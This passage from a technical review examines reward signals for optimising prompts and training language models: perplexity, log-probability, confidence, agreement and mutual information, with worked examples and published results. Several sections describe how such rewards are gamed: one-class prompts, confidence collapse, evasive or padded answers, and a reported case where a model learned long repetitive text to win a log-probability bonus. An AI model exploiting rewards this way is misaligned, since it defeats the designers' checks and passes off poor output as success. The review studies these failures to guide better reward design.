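| Perplexity plus F1 | 84.2 | 32.3 | 96.5 |

With perplexity alone as the reward, training produced worse prompts than the ones it started from. Accuracy fell by 16.8 points on AG News, and exact match fell by 11.4 points on Natural Questions, about half of the original score. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a direct link between perplexity and the final metric. Questions that the model has almost no chance of answering correctly may have added to the problem. A one-token answer with probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with probability 0.001 has a perplexity of 1,000, so a few such questions can outweigh all the others in an average. Kong and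 colleagues do not show the prompts that the perplexity reward produced, which would help to identify the cause.

Adding perplexity to F1 gave the best result on Natural Questions, perhaps because perplexity separates prompts that F1 scores equally. But the evidence for a benefit is weak. The gain over F1 alone is 1.7 points on 3,610 test questions, about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent, and the combination did slightly worse than F1 on the other two datasets. It is also unclear how much perplexity contributed, because the paper describes the reward only as a sum, and F1 cannot exceed 1 while perplexity has no upper limit.

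*PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had more success with a search method that scores prompts by cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the reference output. To diagnose a prompt, the method masks one phrase at a time and measures how much the score changes. Its prompts averaged 80.6% accuracy on 23 reasoning tasks from the BBH benchmark, against 78.0% for the next best method, but its lead on GSM8K was only 0.1 points. These results show that a search using log-probability can find good prompts, but not that log-probability is a better reward than accuracy, because the methods also differ in how they write new prompts.

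For tasks with a preferred and a rejected response instead of a single right answer, Zhao and colleagues score a prompt by the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. Raising both log-probabilities by the same amount doesn't change the score.

### Prompts that push every input into one class

Deng and colleagues warned that a policy rewarded for the probability of the right label may find a prompt that makes the model nearly certain of one class whatever the input. For example, a batch might contain 11 positive reviews and five negative ones. One prompt might lead the task model to give "positive" a probability of 0.99 for every review, while another leads it to give the right label a probability of 0.6 each time.

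| | Always "positive" at 0.99 | Always right at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most probable label | 69% | 100% |
| Mean probability of the right label | 0.684 | 0.600 |
| Mean log-probability of the right label | −1.45 | −0.51 |

The prompt that ignores the reviews scores higher on mean probability. Log-probability reverses the ranking, because that prompt gives the right answer for each of the five negative reviews a log-probability of ln 0.01, or −4.6. Although the logarithm overweights hopeless questions, it is useful here because it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

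Deng and colleagues use a piecewise reward instead. For each example, they compute the gap $g$ between the probability of the right label and the highest probability of any other label, and multiply it by a weight that depends on whether the prediction is correct:

$$R = \begin{cases} 200\,g & \text{if } g > 0 \text{ (correct)} \\ 180\,g & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They tuned the weights on validation data, and a prompt's reward is the average over all the training examples. In the example above, the prompt that always favours "positive" has a gap of +0.98 on positive reviews, which gives a reward of 196, and −0.98 on negative ones, which gives −176.4. The prompt that is always right has a gap of 0.2, which gives a reward of 40 on every review.

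| Batch | Always "positive" at 0.99 | Always right at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 positive, 8 negative | 9.8 | 40 |
| 11 positive, 5 negative | 79.6 | 40 |

The piecewise reward ranks the two prompts correctly on the balanced batch but not on the unbalanced one. Plain mean probability also ranks them correctly on the balanced batch, giving the worse prompt 0.5 and the better one 0.6. The protection against misranking therefore comes mostly from balanced data, which Deng and colleagues had because they trained on 16 examples per class.

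The unequal weights make this exploit slightly easier. With two labels, the gap is twice the right label's probability minus one, so equal weights would rank prompts exactly as mean probability does. Multiplying the gap by 200 for correct predictions and by 180 for wrong ones adds a small bonus for confidence, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The one-class prompt therefore wins once the larger class makes up 58% of the batch, compared with 60% under mean probability.

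Deng and colleagues also describe a more general design, in which the reward jumps when a prompt reaches a target, such as a certain accuracy on every class. That would address the exploit directly, but their formula has no such jump, because both branches are zero at $g = 0$. Averaging the reward within each class and then across classes is a simpler remedy for unbalanced data. In the example, this restores the scores from the balanced batch.

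The ablation compared training with and without the piecewise component on SST-2 and AG News, using five random seeds and a small classifier, distilRoBERTa-base. Training with the piecewise reward produced strong prompts more consistently and gave better average validation accuracy. This is evidence that the piecewise reward stabilises training, but the experiment did not measure how often either reward produced one-class prompts.

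### The same reward for training a model's weights

Since 2025, researchers have widely used this reward to train models to reason, changing the weights of the model that answers. One motivation is that programs often fail to recognise correct answers outside mathematics. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite averages showing that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct maths answers, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

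In these methods, the model writes its reasoning, and the training program puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the same model gives the reference answer after that reasoning. A near miss therefore earns more than a worse answer only if its reasoning makes the right answer more likely. Yu and colleagues argue that when the reference is 200, a response of 199 is usually better than a response of 1, and that the probability reward can reflect this. When they added it to a rule-based reward on maths data, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on the Minerva maths benchmark.

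#### Less noise, if only one answer is right

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved that rewarding the reference answer's probability is equivalent on average to rewarding an exact match, provided that only one string counts as correct. The probability reward is also less noisy. If the model answers correctly 30% of the time after a given piece of reasoning, the exact-match reward is 1 on 30% of tries and 0 on the rest, while the probability reward is 0.3 every time.

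This advantage also applies to prompts. When the task model answers directly, the probability reward removes all sampling noise. In the earlier example with 30 questions, each prompt needed 600 responses to reduce the noise to the size of the real differences. Thirty passes through the model would give each prompt's exact expected accuracy on those questions, provided the model samples its answers. If the model reasons first, the randomness in its reasoning remains.

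An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Zhou, Liu and colleagues' method scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many subjects, compared with 65.9% when a separate model checked the answers. For smaller models, the two approaches scored within half a point of each other. They are no longer equivalent when an answer has several correct forms, such as "8/5" and "1.6", because the reward counts only the form in the dataset. Adding alternative forms to the training data improved results slightly. If used to train a prompt policy, this reward would also favour instructions to write answers in the dataset's style.

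They also found a correlation of 0.82 between the model's confidence in the right answer and its accuracy over the course of training. This is consistent with the weak correlation that Cho and colleagues found. Confidence and accuracy both tend to rise as a model improves, so they can be strongly correlated over a training run and still rank two similar prompts differently.

#### Long answers

The probability of a whole answer shrinks quickly with length, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues kept only answers of fewer than seven tokens. Yu and colleagues instead averaged the token probabilities. When they replaced this average with the likelihood of the whole sequence, accuracy on TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. They also checked the reward against human judgements of correctness on 50 general and 50 maths questions. The reward separated right from wrong responses better than a trained checking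 model on both sets.

Averaging also has a weakness, because high probabilities on easy tokens can hide a low probability on the token that determines whether the answer is correct. If nine tokens of an answer have probability 0.95 and the deciding token has 0.01, the mean is 0.86. Raising the deciding token's probability to 0.99 increases the mean only to 0.95.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions directly. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers.

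| Reward during training | Most probable token at each step | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4 | 47.3 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 |

The rewards perform nearly equally well when the model outputs its most probable tokens, but log-probability does much worse when the model samples. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that training on log-probability makes a model spread some probability over all plausible answers, so that it is never confidently wrong. When the model samples, it will then sometimes output a wrong one.

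On long answers, such as mathematical proofs, the probability reward taught the models almost nothing. A 100-token answer with an average log-probability of −1.2 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻⁵², so the differences in reward between responses are tiny. Rewarding log-probability instead improved the models' predictions of the reference proofs, but their reasoning nearly disappeared. With a Llama model, it shrank from 474 tokens to nine, and the result was no better than ordinary training on the proofs without reasoning. Before training, shorter reasoning already went with a higher log-probability for the reference answer, which probably started the decline. The later *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses log-probability, presenting it as a denser alternative to a pass-or-fail check.

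A prompt policy could fail in a similar way by learning to tell the task model to skip its reasoning. It also might not achieve all the gains in these experiments, which trained the model's weights. Training the weights makes useful reasoning more likely and also directly raises the probability of the reference answer after that reasoning. With a frozen task model, the second effect is absent, and any improvement has to come from the wording of the prompt.

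## Rewarding the model's confidence when no answer is known

Many tasks have plenty of questions but no reference answers. For these, a designer can reward prompts that make the task model confident in its answers. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so a prompt that raises its confidence also raises its accuracy. But a model that is calibrated under ordinary prompts may not be calibrated under a prompt that training selected because it raises confidence.

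*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a Transformer meeting certain technical conditions predicts even one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite giving it very low perplexity. The proof does not show how easily training would find such a sequence.

### Signals that need no labels

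For a given prompt, let $P_k$ be the task model's distribution over the possible answers to question $k$, and let $\bar P$ be the average of these distributions over $K$ questions. When the model generates a response $y_1,\dots,y_T$, let $q_t$ be its distribution over the token at position $t$. $H$ is entropy and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Signal | Formula | Value rewarded |
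|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the prompt | $\exp\big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \ln P_M(s_i)\big)$ | Low |
| Answer entropy | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(P_k)$ | Low or high, depending on the method |
| Label balance | $H$ of the share of questions given each label | High |
| Mutual information | $H(\bar P)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(P_k)$ | High |
| Token entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(q_t)$ | Low |
| Response probability | $\prod_t q_t(y_t)$ | High |
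| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, q_t)$ | High |
| Agreement | Share of sampled answers that match the most common one | High |

In the first row, $s_1,\dots,s_L$ are the tokens of the prompt with the question inserted, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. This signal measures how familiar the wording is and does not depend on the answer.

Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from an even spread. Unlike negative entropy, which cannot exceed zero, it has no upper limit. With two options, raising the likelier option's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers entropy by 0.05 but raises self-certainty from 1.61 to 2.76.

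An agreement reward can compare several answers sampled with one prompt, or answers from many prompts. Both methods need short answers that a program can match, so they do not suit essays or advice.

Researchers disagree about whether to reward high or low answer entropy. One early method for ordering the worked examples in a prompt selects for high entropy, because near-certainty can mean that the model has fixed on one label. A later method selects for low entropy, on the assumption that a confident model has understood the task.

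### A two-class example

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews. The table compares four prompts, with entropies in natural-log units (nats).

| Effect of the prompt | Accuracy | Answer entropy | Entropy of the average, $H(\bar P)$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" at 0.99 | 50% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.5 for each label | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
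| Right label at 0.9 | 100% | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Wrong label at 0.9 | 0% | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 |

Selecting for low answer entropy picks the first prompt, and selecting for high answer entropy picks the second. Both prompts are useless because their answers do not depend on the review at all. Mutual information measures that dependence, so selecting for it rejects both.

But mutual information does not distinguish the third prompt from the fourth. Swapping the two labels everywhere leaves every entropy unchanged, so a perfect labelling and a perfectly inverted one get the same score. A handful of labelled reviews would be enough to identify the correct one.

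Mutual information also does not depend on which feature of the reviews the model uses. A prompt that led the model to label long reviews "positive" and short ones "negative", each with probability 0.9, would also score 0.368 if half the reviews were long. When the classes are unbalanced, labelling by length can score higher than labelling correctly. If 95% of the reviews are positive, a prompt that leads the model to give the right label with probability 0.9 scores 0.080, while the prompt that leads it to label by length still scores 0.368.

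Other label-free scores have similar problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) scores a set of labels by how well a model can predict each one from the others. Giving every example the same label would make each label easy to predict, so the method also checks that the labels are logically consistent.

### Choosing among fixed prompts

*An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) proposed choosing prompts by mutual information and tested the method on eight datasets with 20 prompts each. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the chosen prompt's accuracy was on average 90% of the way from the mean accuracy to the best, and on three datasets the chosen prompt was the best of the 20.

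The method was less reliable with smaller models. On two datasets, hardly any prompt beat chance with any model. On the other six, mutual information picked an above-average prompt 83% of the time across all eight models, and every time with the two largest.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest controlled comparison, in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*. They tested the main signals on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each, using ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters. No method was always best. Label balance did well when the true labels were balanced, and mutual information did best when they were not. Neither low prompt perplexity nor high answer entropy was the best signal on any dataset, and the prompts selected with them were on average no better than the average prompt.

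Selecting for low answer entropy worked much better than selecting for high entropy and about as well as label balance, even though low entropy picks the worst kind of prompt in the two-class example. But Yang and colleagues selected from sensible prompts that people had checked, and they left out datasets on which every prompt did worse than chance. A prompt policy, however, can write prompts that no person would have put on their list.

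The table gives average scores for a 2.7-billion-parameter model, whose results were typical. Macro F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each label, then averages the scores over the labels.

| Prompt selected by | Macro F1 | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Label balance, the best existing method | 0.597 | 87.8% |
| Label balance plus low answer entropy | 0.645 | 95.0% |
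| Mutual information with calibration | 0.676 | 96.8% |

The best possible score, that of the best prompt in hindsight, is 0.680 without calibration and 0.698 with it. The calibrated method produces one prompt for the task, whereas the method in the second row chooses a different prompt for each question.

### What calibration adds

The calibration method that Yang and colleagues introduced divides each label's probability by its average over all the questions:

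$$\tilde P_k(y)=\frac{P_k(y)}{\bar P(y)}$$

For example, a prompt might lead the model to give "positive" a probability of 0.9 on positive reviews and 0.6 on negative ones, so it labels every review positive. In a balanced batch, the average probability is 0.75 for "positive" and 0.25 for "negative". Dividing by these averages gives a negative review calibrated scores of 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for "positive" and 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for "negative", so the model now labels it correctly. If a prompt gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 on every review, both calibrated scores are 1, so the false confidence no longer favours either label.

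Calibration helped only when it was used both to choose the prompt and to adjust the model's answers. Using it only to choose the prompt made the results worse. A system that relies on calibration therefore needs access to the model's probabilities both during training and in use. Two older calibration methods, which estimate the model's bias from empty or meaningless inputs such as "N/A", lowered performance.

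Calibration can also go wrong when one label really is more common, because it treats any overall preference for that label as bias. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) instead includes the frequency of each label in its confidence measure. It argues that raw confidence cannot distinguish reasonable hesitation on rare, hard cases from overconfidence on common, easy ones.

### Tests on newer models

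The ten models in Yang and colleagues' comparison date from 2019 to 2022 and lacked the instruction training that is now standard. Later evidence is more scattered, but it also counts against prompt perplexity. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took a set of user requests and produced ten fluent paraphrases of each. Llama-2-70B-chat's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.4% with the worst wording of each request and 54.9% with the best. Perplexity did not reliably predict which wording would do badly.

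*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) reports that Qwen and Llama models solved maths problems more often when the problem text had low perplexity. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used entropy instead and found a rank correlation with accuracy of only 0.07. Neither paper compares different instructions for the same problem, so neither tests whether these measures can identify better instructions.

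When an interface hides the model's probabilities, a designer can ask the model to state its confidence in words. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten instruction-trained models with five versions of each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, every model stated a confidence well above both its accuracy and the confidence implied by its token probabilities. Moving the instruction within the prompt also changed accuracy on classification tasks by tens of percentage points.

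Prompt optimisation can make stated confidence more accurate, but this requires labels. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) gave prompt optimisers feedback on the gap between stated confidence and correctness. With this feedback, GEPA improved accuracy and calibration on HotpotQA. But when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the prompts, the feedback did not help on a maths benchmark and slightly lowered performance on another.

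### Which tokens to measure

When a model reasons before answering, its confidence in the final answer is much more informative than its confidence in the whole response. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li et al., 2025) tested several scores on a benchmark with one correct and nine wrong solutions per maths problem. All the scores used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, without extra training.

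| Score used to pick a solution | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole solution | 2.1% |
| Random choice | 10.0% |
| Rating written by the model | 13.3% |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the solution is right | 16.6% |
| Mean probability of the final answer's tokens | 27.1% |

Perplexity did worse than chance, so it systematically favoured wrong solutions. Du and colleagues attribute this to the many tokens that have nothing to do with correctness. Even the best score was right only just over a quarter of the time, although accuracy reached 33% to 40% with larger Qwen models.

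For a prompt policy, this suggests measuring confidence only on the final answer. That would also remove any direct reward for filling the rest of the response with predictable text.

### Training a model on its own confidence

Most of the evidence on optimising confidence comes from training the answering model's weights. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENT, which rewards a model for low token entropy. The table shows percentage accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AMC is an easier maths contest than AIME, and GPQA consists of PhD-level science questions.

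| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Reward for correct format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

RENT beat the format reward on four of the five benchmarks, so the model learned more than how to present its answers. But on every benchmark except GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions. Because they used no reference answers, this is a legitimate way to adapt a model to a known set of questions, but it does not show that the gains carry over to new ones. On GSM8K, which has separate test questions, RENT added only half a point. It raised a weaker Mistral model's GSM8K accuracy much more, from 38.1% to 49.2%, while the format reward reached 39.3%.

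On the Qwen model, RENT averaged 57.7% over the five benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for rewarding agreement and 55.5% for rewarding self-certainty. RENT's lead over agreement comes entirely from the 30 AIME problems. Random rewards raised the average from 50.2% to 52.8%, so part of the improvement did not depend on measuring confidence.

### Sharpening

Rewarding confidence makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favours. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this sharpening and analyse it for the agreement reward, where a response earns 1 if it gives the majority answer and 0 otherwise. If the majority answer has probability $p$ at the start of a round, the best possible outcome of the round is

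$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of a KL penalty measured from the model at the start of that round. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. He and colleagues proved that the probability approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. The formula contains nothing about whether that answer is right.

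They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding the average log-probability of its responses. On 22 problems the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Rise and collapse

On a set of about 17,000 maths problems, He and colleagues found that the agreement reward at first worked as well as training on the right answers, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned four settings for each of five confidence rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

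The rewards failed in different ways, which mostly follow from their formulas:

- **Response probability** led to very short responses, because a text's probability shrinks with its length. Five tokens at 0.9 each have a probability of 0.59, while 100 tokens at 0.99 each have only 0.37.
- **Token entropy** led to repetition. If 50 tokens average 0.5 nats, adding 150 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats lowers the average to 0.13. Rewarding the average log-probability of the response had the same effect.
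- **Self-certainty and agreement** declined more slowly. Agreement compares only final answers, so repeated text does not raise it directly.

With the agreement reward, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Even when the 32 problems were chosen because the majority answer was usually wrong, training raised accuracy on two maths contests, although accuracy on the 32 problems fell to zero. He and colleagues suggest that with so few problems the model changes its answers to those problems without changing much else.

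### Why larger training sets collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of training-set size with a simple model of $N$ problems, each with two possible answers. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of the first answer to problem $i$. Under the agreement reward it changes at the rate

$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F$ is the average push towards a problem's current majority answer, $\langle F\rangle$ is the mean of $F$ over all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a parameter that shifts every answer the same way. In a real model, this shift could be a general preference for a certain number or format.

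The first term makes each problem's own answer more certain. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term does not shrink. While most problems are still undecided, a slight tilt towards one answer reinforces itself, and this period lasts longer when there are more problems. Above a critical number of problems, about 536 in one set of simulations, the tilt grows until every problem ends up with the same answer.

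Ding then trained a small Transformer to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A version that could not shift all its answers together never collapsed, and adding a shared shift brought the collapse back. However, predictions based on the network before training were right in only 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk of collapse. The experiment supports the mechanism, but its setting is far from that of a large language model.

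One remedy is to reward balanced answers across the batch, as methods that adapt image classifiers without labels do. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) describes some that tune numerical prompt parameters to give low entropy for each image and high entropy across categories, which is close to maximising mutual information.

In Ding's network, a reward for balance stopped the model from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance. The answers were confident and balanced but followed a pattern unrelated to the task, as with the prompt that sorts reviews by length.

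A task prompt resembles Ding's shared parameter, because changing it affects the answers to every question. The prompt has no equivalent of the per-problem adjustments that protected small training sets. If the analogy holds, using few questions will not protect a prompt policy from collapse, though Ding did not test this.

### Scoring by a second model

Another option is to measure how predictable the response is to a different model. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a response $y$ to a question $x$ by its average log-probability under a frozen second model $V$, the verifier:

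$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P_V(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Their main experiments use a version that scores each token separately. They trained the weights of small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to follow open-ended instructions. Two judge models preferred the trained models' responses to those of the starting models in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a preference.

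To test whether the choice of verifier matters, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several verifiers. Its win rate against the starting model was 70.0% with a larger Gemma model as verifier, 63.0% with the same Qwen model and 55.8% with a verifier whose weights were random. The random verifier's result suggests that some of the gain did not depend on the verifier's training. Gemma's advantage could come from its independence from the Qwen model or from its greater ability. A larger Qwen verifier brought no further gain, which is some evidence that independence explains the advantage.

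A second model can catch errors that are peculiar to the first, but not errors that both make. It also still rewards predictable text, which can favour bland answers. For the total log-probability of a response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ln P_V(y\mid x)\big]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,P_V)-H(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution of responses being trained. The first term draws the responses towards those the verifier would give. The second rewards less variety, so with nothing else in the objective, the best strategy is always to give the verifier's single most likely response.

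When this reward is used to optimise prompts, the verifier should receive the original question but not the optimised prompt. Otherwise a prompt such as "Reply only with 'It depends'" would earn a nearly perfect score, because the verifier could predict the response from the prompt.

### What can go wrong when only the prompt changes

Freezing the task model removes one cause of collapse. When training changes the weights of a task model that also produces the reward, the reward changes too, so an error can reinforce itself. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a model that graded its own answers. In one experiment, 72% of its grades initially agreed with those of a stronger model. After the first update, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the grader was updated along with the model,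 but by only 0.1 points when the grader stayed frozen. *Conf-Profile* (2025) also takes its confidence scores from a frozen model, to stop the trained model from inflating its own reward.

If the task model is frozen, its expected confidence for a given prompt doesn't change during training. But the reward can still be wrong for some prompts, and the policy can find those prompts. Zhu and colleagues also showed that adding text to a prompt can raise a model's grades for its own answers without improving the answers.

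With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ measured from the starting policy, the optimal policy multiplies each prompt's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the prompt's reward. In the two-class example, if the reward is negative answer entropy, the prompt that always gives "positive" scores 0.269 higher than the accurate one. At $\beta = 0.04$, the weight that Batorski and colleagues used, this difference multiplies its probability relative to the accurate prompt by about 830. Even if the starting policy were 100 times more likely to write the accurate prompt, the optimal policy would be about eight times more likely to write the useless one.

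The table lists which failures a prompt policy could produce. It follows from how the rewards work, since the experiments on collapse trained weights.

| Failure | Possible with a frozen task model? |
|---|---|
| The same answer to every question | Yes, if the wording strongly favours one label |
| Very short responses | Yes, if the prompt asks for a single word |
| Repetition | Yes, if the prompt asks the model to restate or repeat text |
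| Balanced answers based on the wrong feature | Yes, if the prompt describes the task wrongly |
| Rising confidence under an unchanged prompt | No |
| A wrong majority answer that reinforces itself | Only if the majority comes from the prompts currently in training |

To prevent the last failure, a designer can collect answers from a varied set of prompts before training and keep the majority answers fixed. Some of those answers will be wrong, but the policy cannot change them.

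Leaked answers are a greater danger here than under a task-success reward because confidence and agreement rewards reinforce them even when they are wrong, while a task-success reward reinforces only correct ones. If the prompt contains the statement that the answer is 42, nearly every sampled response will give 42, and agreement will be close to 100% even if the right answer is 17.

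## Why some rewards favour generic or evasive answers

A probability reward can favour an evasive answer even when the task model gives the right answer substantial probability, because probability is divided among many possible specific answers but only a few vague ones. Right-or-wrong scoring instead rewards guessing, because it gives "I don't know" no credit.

### One evasive answer against many specific ones

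Suppose a patient describes a cough and asks a model for the cause. The model gives fifteen diagnoses a probability of 2% each (30% in total) and gives "It depends on several factors" 10%. The other 60% is spread over many other replies, none above 2%. The model is three times as likely to give one of the fifteen diagnoses as the evasive reply, but the evasive reply is the most probable single reply. Its log-probability is −2.3, against −3.9 for each diagnosis, so a reward for response probability ranks it first.

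A prompt policy can widen this gap. The prompt "Name the most likely cause" might make the task model name each of the fifteen illnesses equally often, for an average log-probability of −2.7. The prompt "Do not commit to a diagnosis" might produce "It depends on several factors" 90% of the time and ten other replies 1% of the time each. The average is then −0.56, so the less useful prompt gets the higher reward.

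Probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "You probably have asthma" and "This sounds like asthma". Adding up the probabilities of equivalent replies would correct for this, but not for real uncertainty among fifteen illnesses.

### Short answers and padded answers

The effect of length depends on whether the reward sums the log-probabilities of the tokens or averages them.

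| Response | Sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens at probability 0.5 | −3.5 | −0.69 |
| 50 tokens at probability 0.9 | −5.3 | −0.11 |

Summing token log-probabilities favours short responses, so a designer might switch to the average to discourage one-word replies. This creates an incentive for long, predictable text. For example, adding 45 tokens of stock phrases, each with probability 0.95, to the five-token answer raises its average log-probability from −0.69 to −0.12 without changing the answer itself.

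### Dull replies and empty translations

Researchers saw this problem in early dialogue systems. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles and ranked its replies by average log-probability. For "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know", at −0.79, while "Twenty-five" scored −1.64. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know", but any particular informative reply was even rarer.

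Their remedy subtracts the reply's general probability from its probability after the message:

$$\text{score}(T)=\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda\log p(T)$$

Here $S$ is the message, $T$ is the reply and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. For example, "It depends on several factors" might have a probability of 10% after the question about the cough and 8% after an average question. With $\lambda = 1$, this reply scores ln(0.10/0.08), or 0.22. A diagnosis with probabilities of 2% and 0.01% scores 5.3.

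On Twitter conversations, a version of this score raised BLEU, which measures word overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22, and the ratio of distinct word pairs to words from 0.107 to 0.270. Subtracting the general probability directly can penalise fluent text as well as dull text, so Li, Galley and colleagues limited direct subtraction to the first few words.

With $\lambda = 1$, the average score over messages and replies is the mutual information between them. As in classification, mutual information doesn't measure correctness, so a wrong diagnosis that is specific to the question can score as high as the right one.

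The most probable output of a machine translation model can be empty. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, that translation was empty. Beam search, the usual method, keeps only a few candidates at each step and never returned an empty translation. It scored 30.3 BLEU, compared with 2.1 for exact search. A probability reward can therefore look harmless under weak optimisation but fail when the search is strong enough to find outputs like these.

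Dividing the score by length gave translations of about the right length. On the subset of sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne tested this, exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 that beam search scored without any correction.

### Where probability and quality part ways

Very improbable text is often incoherent, so higher probability can be a sign of better writing, but only up to a point. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose that this point is where a text's negative log-probability is close to the model's entropy. They asked people to rate stories and summaries by models and human writers. For stories, human-written texts and the best-rated model texts were close to this level, while the worst-rated texts tended to be far more probable. The models were GPT-2 and BART, which predate today's instruction-trained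 systems, so the turning point may be different for those.

A reward that always rises with a response's probability keeps favouring more probable responses even after quality has started to fall. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports a case from training a model's weights, in which responses that passed an automatic check earned a bonus that increased with their average log-probability under a reference model.

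| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | −1.50 | −0.68 |
| Response quality score | 3.98 | 1.91 |
| Length in tokens | 485 | 1,677 |
| Share of two-token sequences that are unique | 0.713 | 0.177 |

The model learned to write long, repetitive text. A reward for total log-probability would have discouraged this change, because the total appears to have fallen from about −730 to −1,140 (estimated by multiplying the average log-probability by the average length). The automatic check did not prevent the change, because a response can satisfy every constraint and still say little.

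The decline is not inevitable. Judge models rated Gorbett and Shirazi's small models higher after they were trained using the average log-probability of their outputs under a second model as the reward. Freezing the task model also limits how far a prompt can push its output towards repetition.

### Typicality bias in human preferences

Human ratings can introduce a similar bias into rewards that do not use probability at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar and predictable text. They model the reward learned from ratings as

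$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the usefulness of response $y$ to request $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a base model that has had no preference training, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters favour the more predictable of two equally useful responses.

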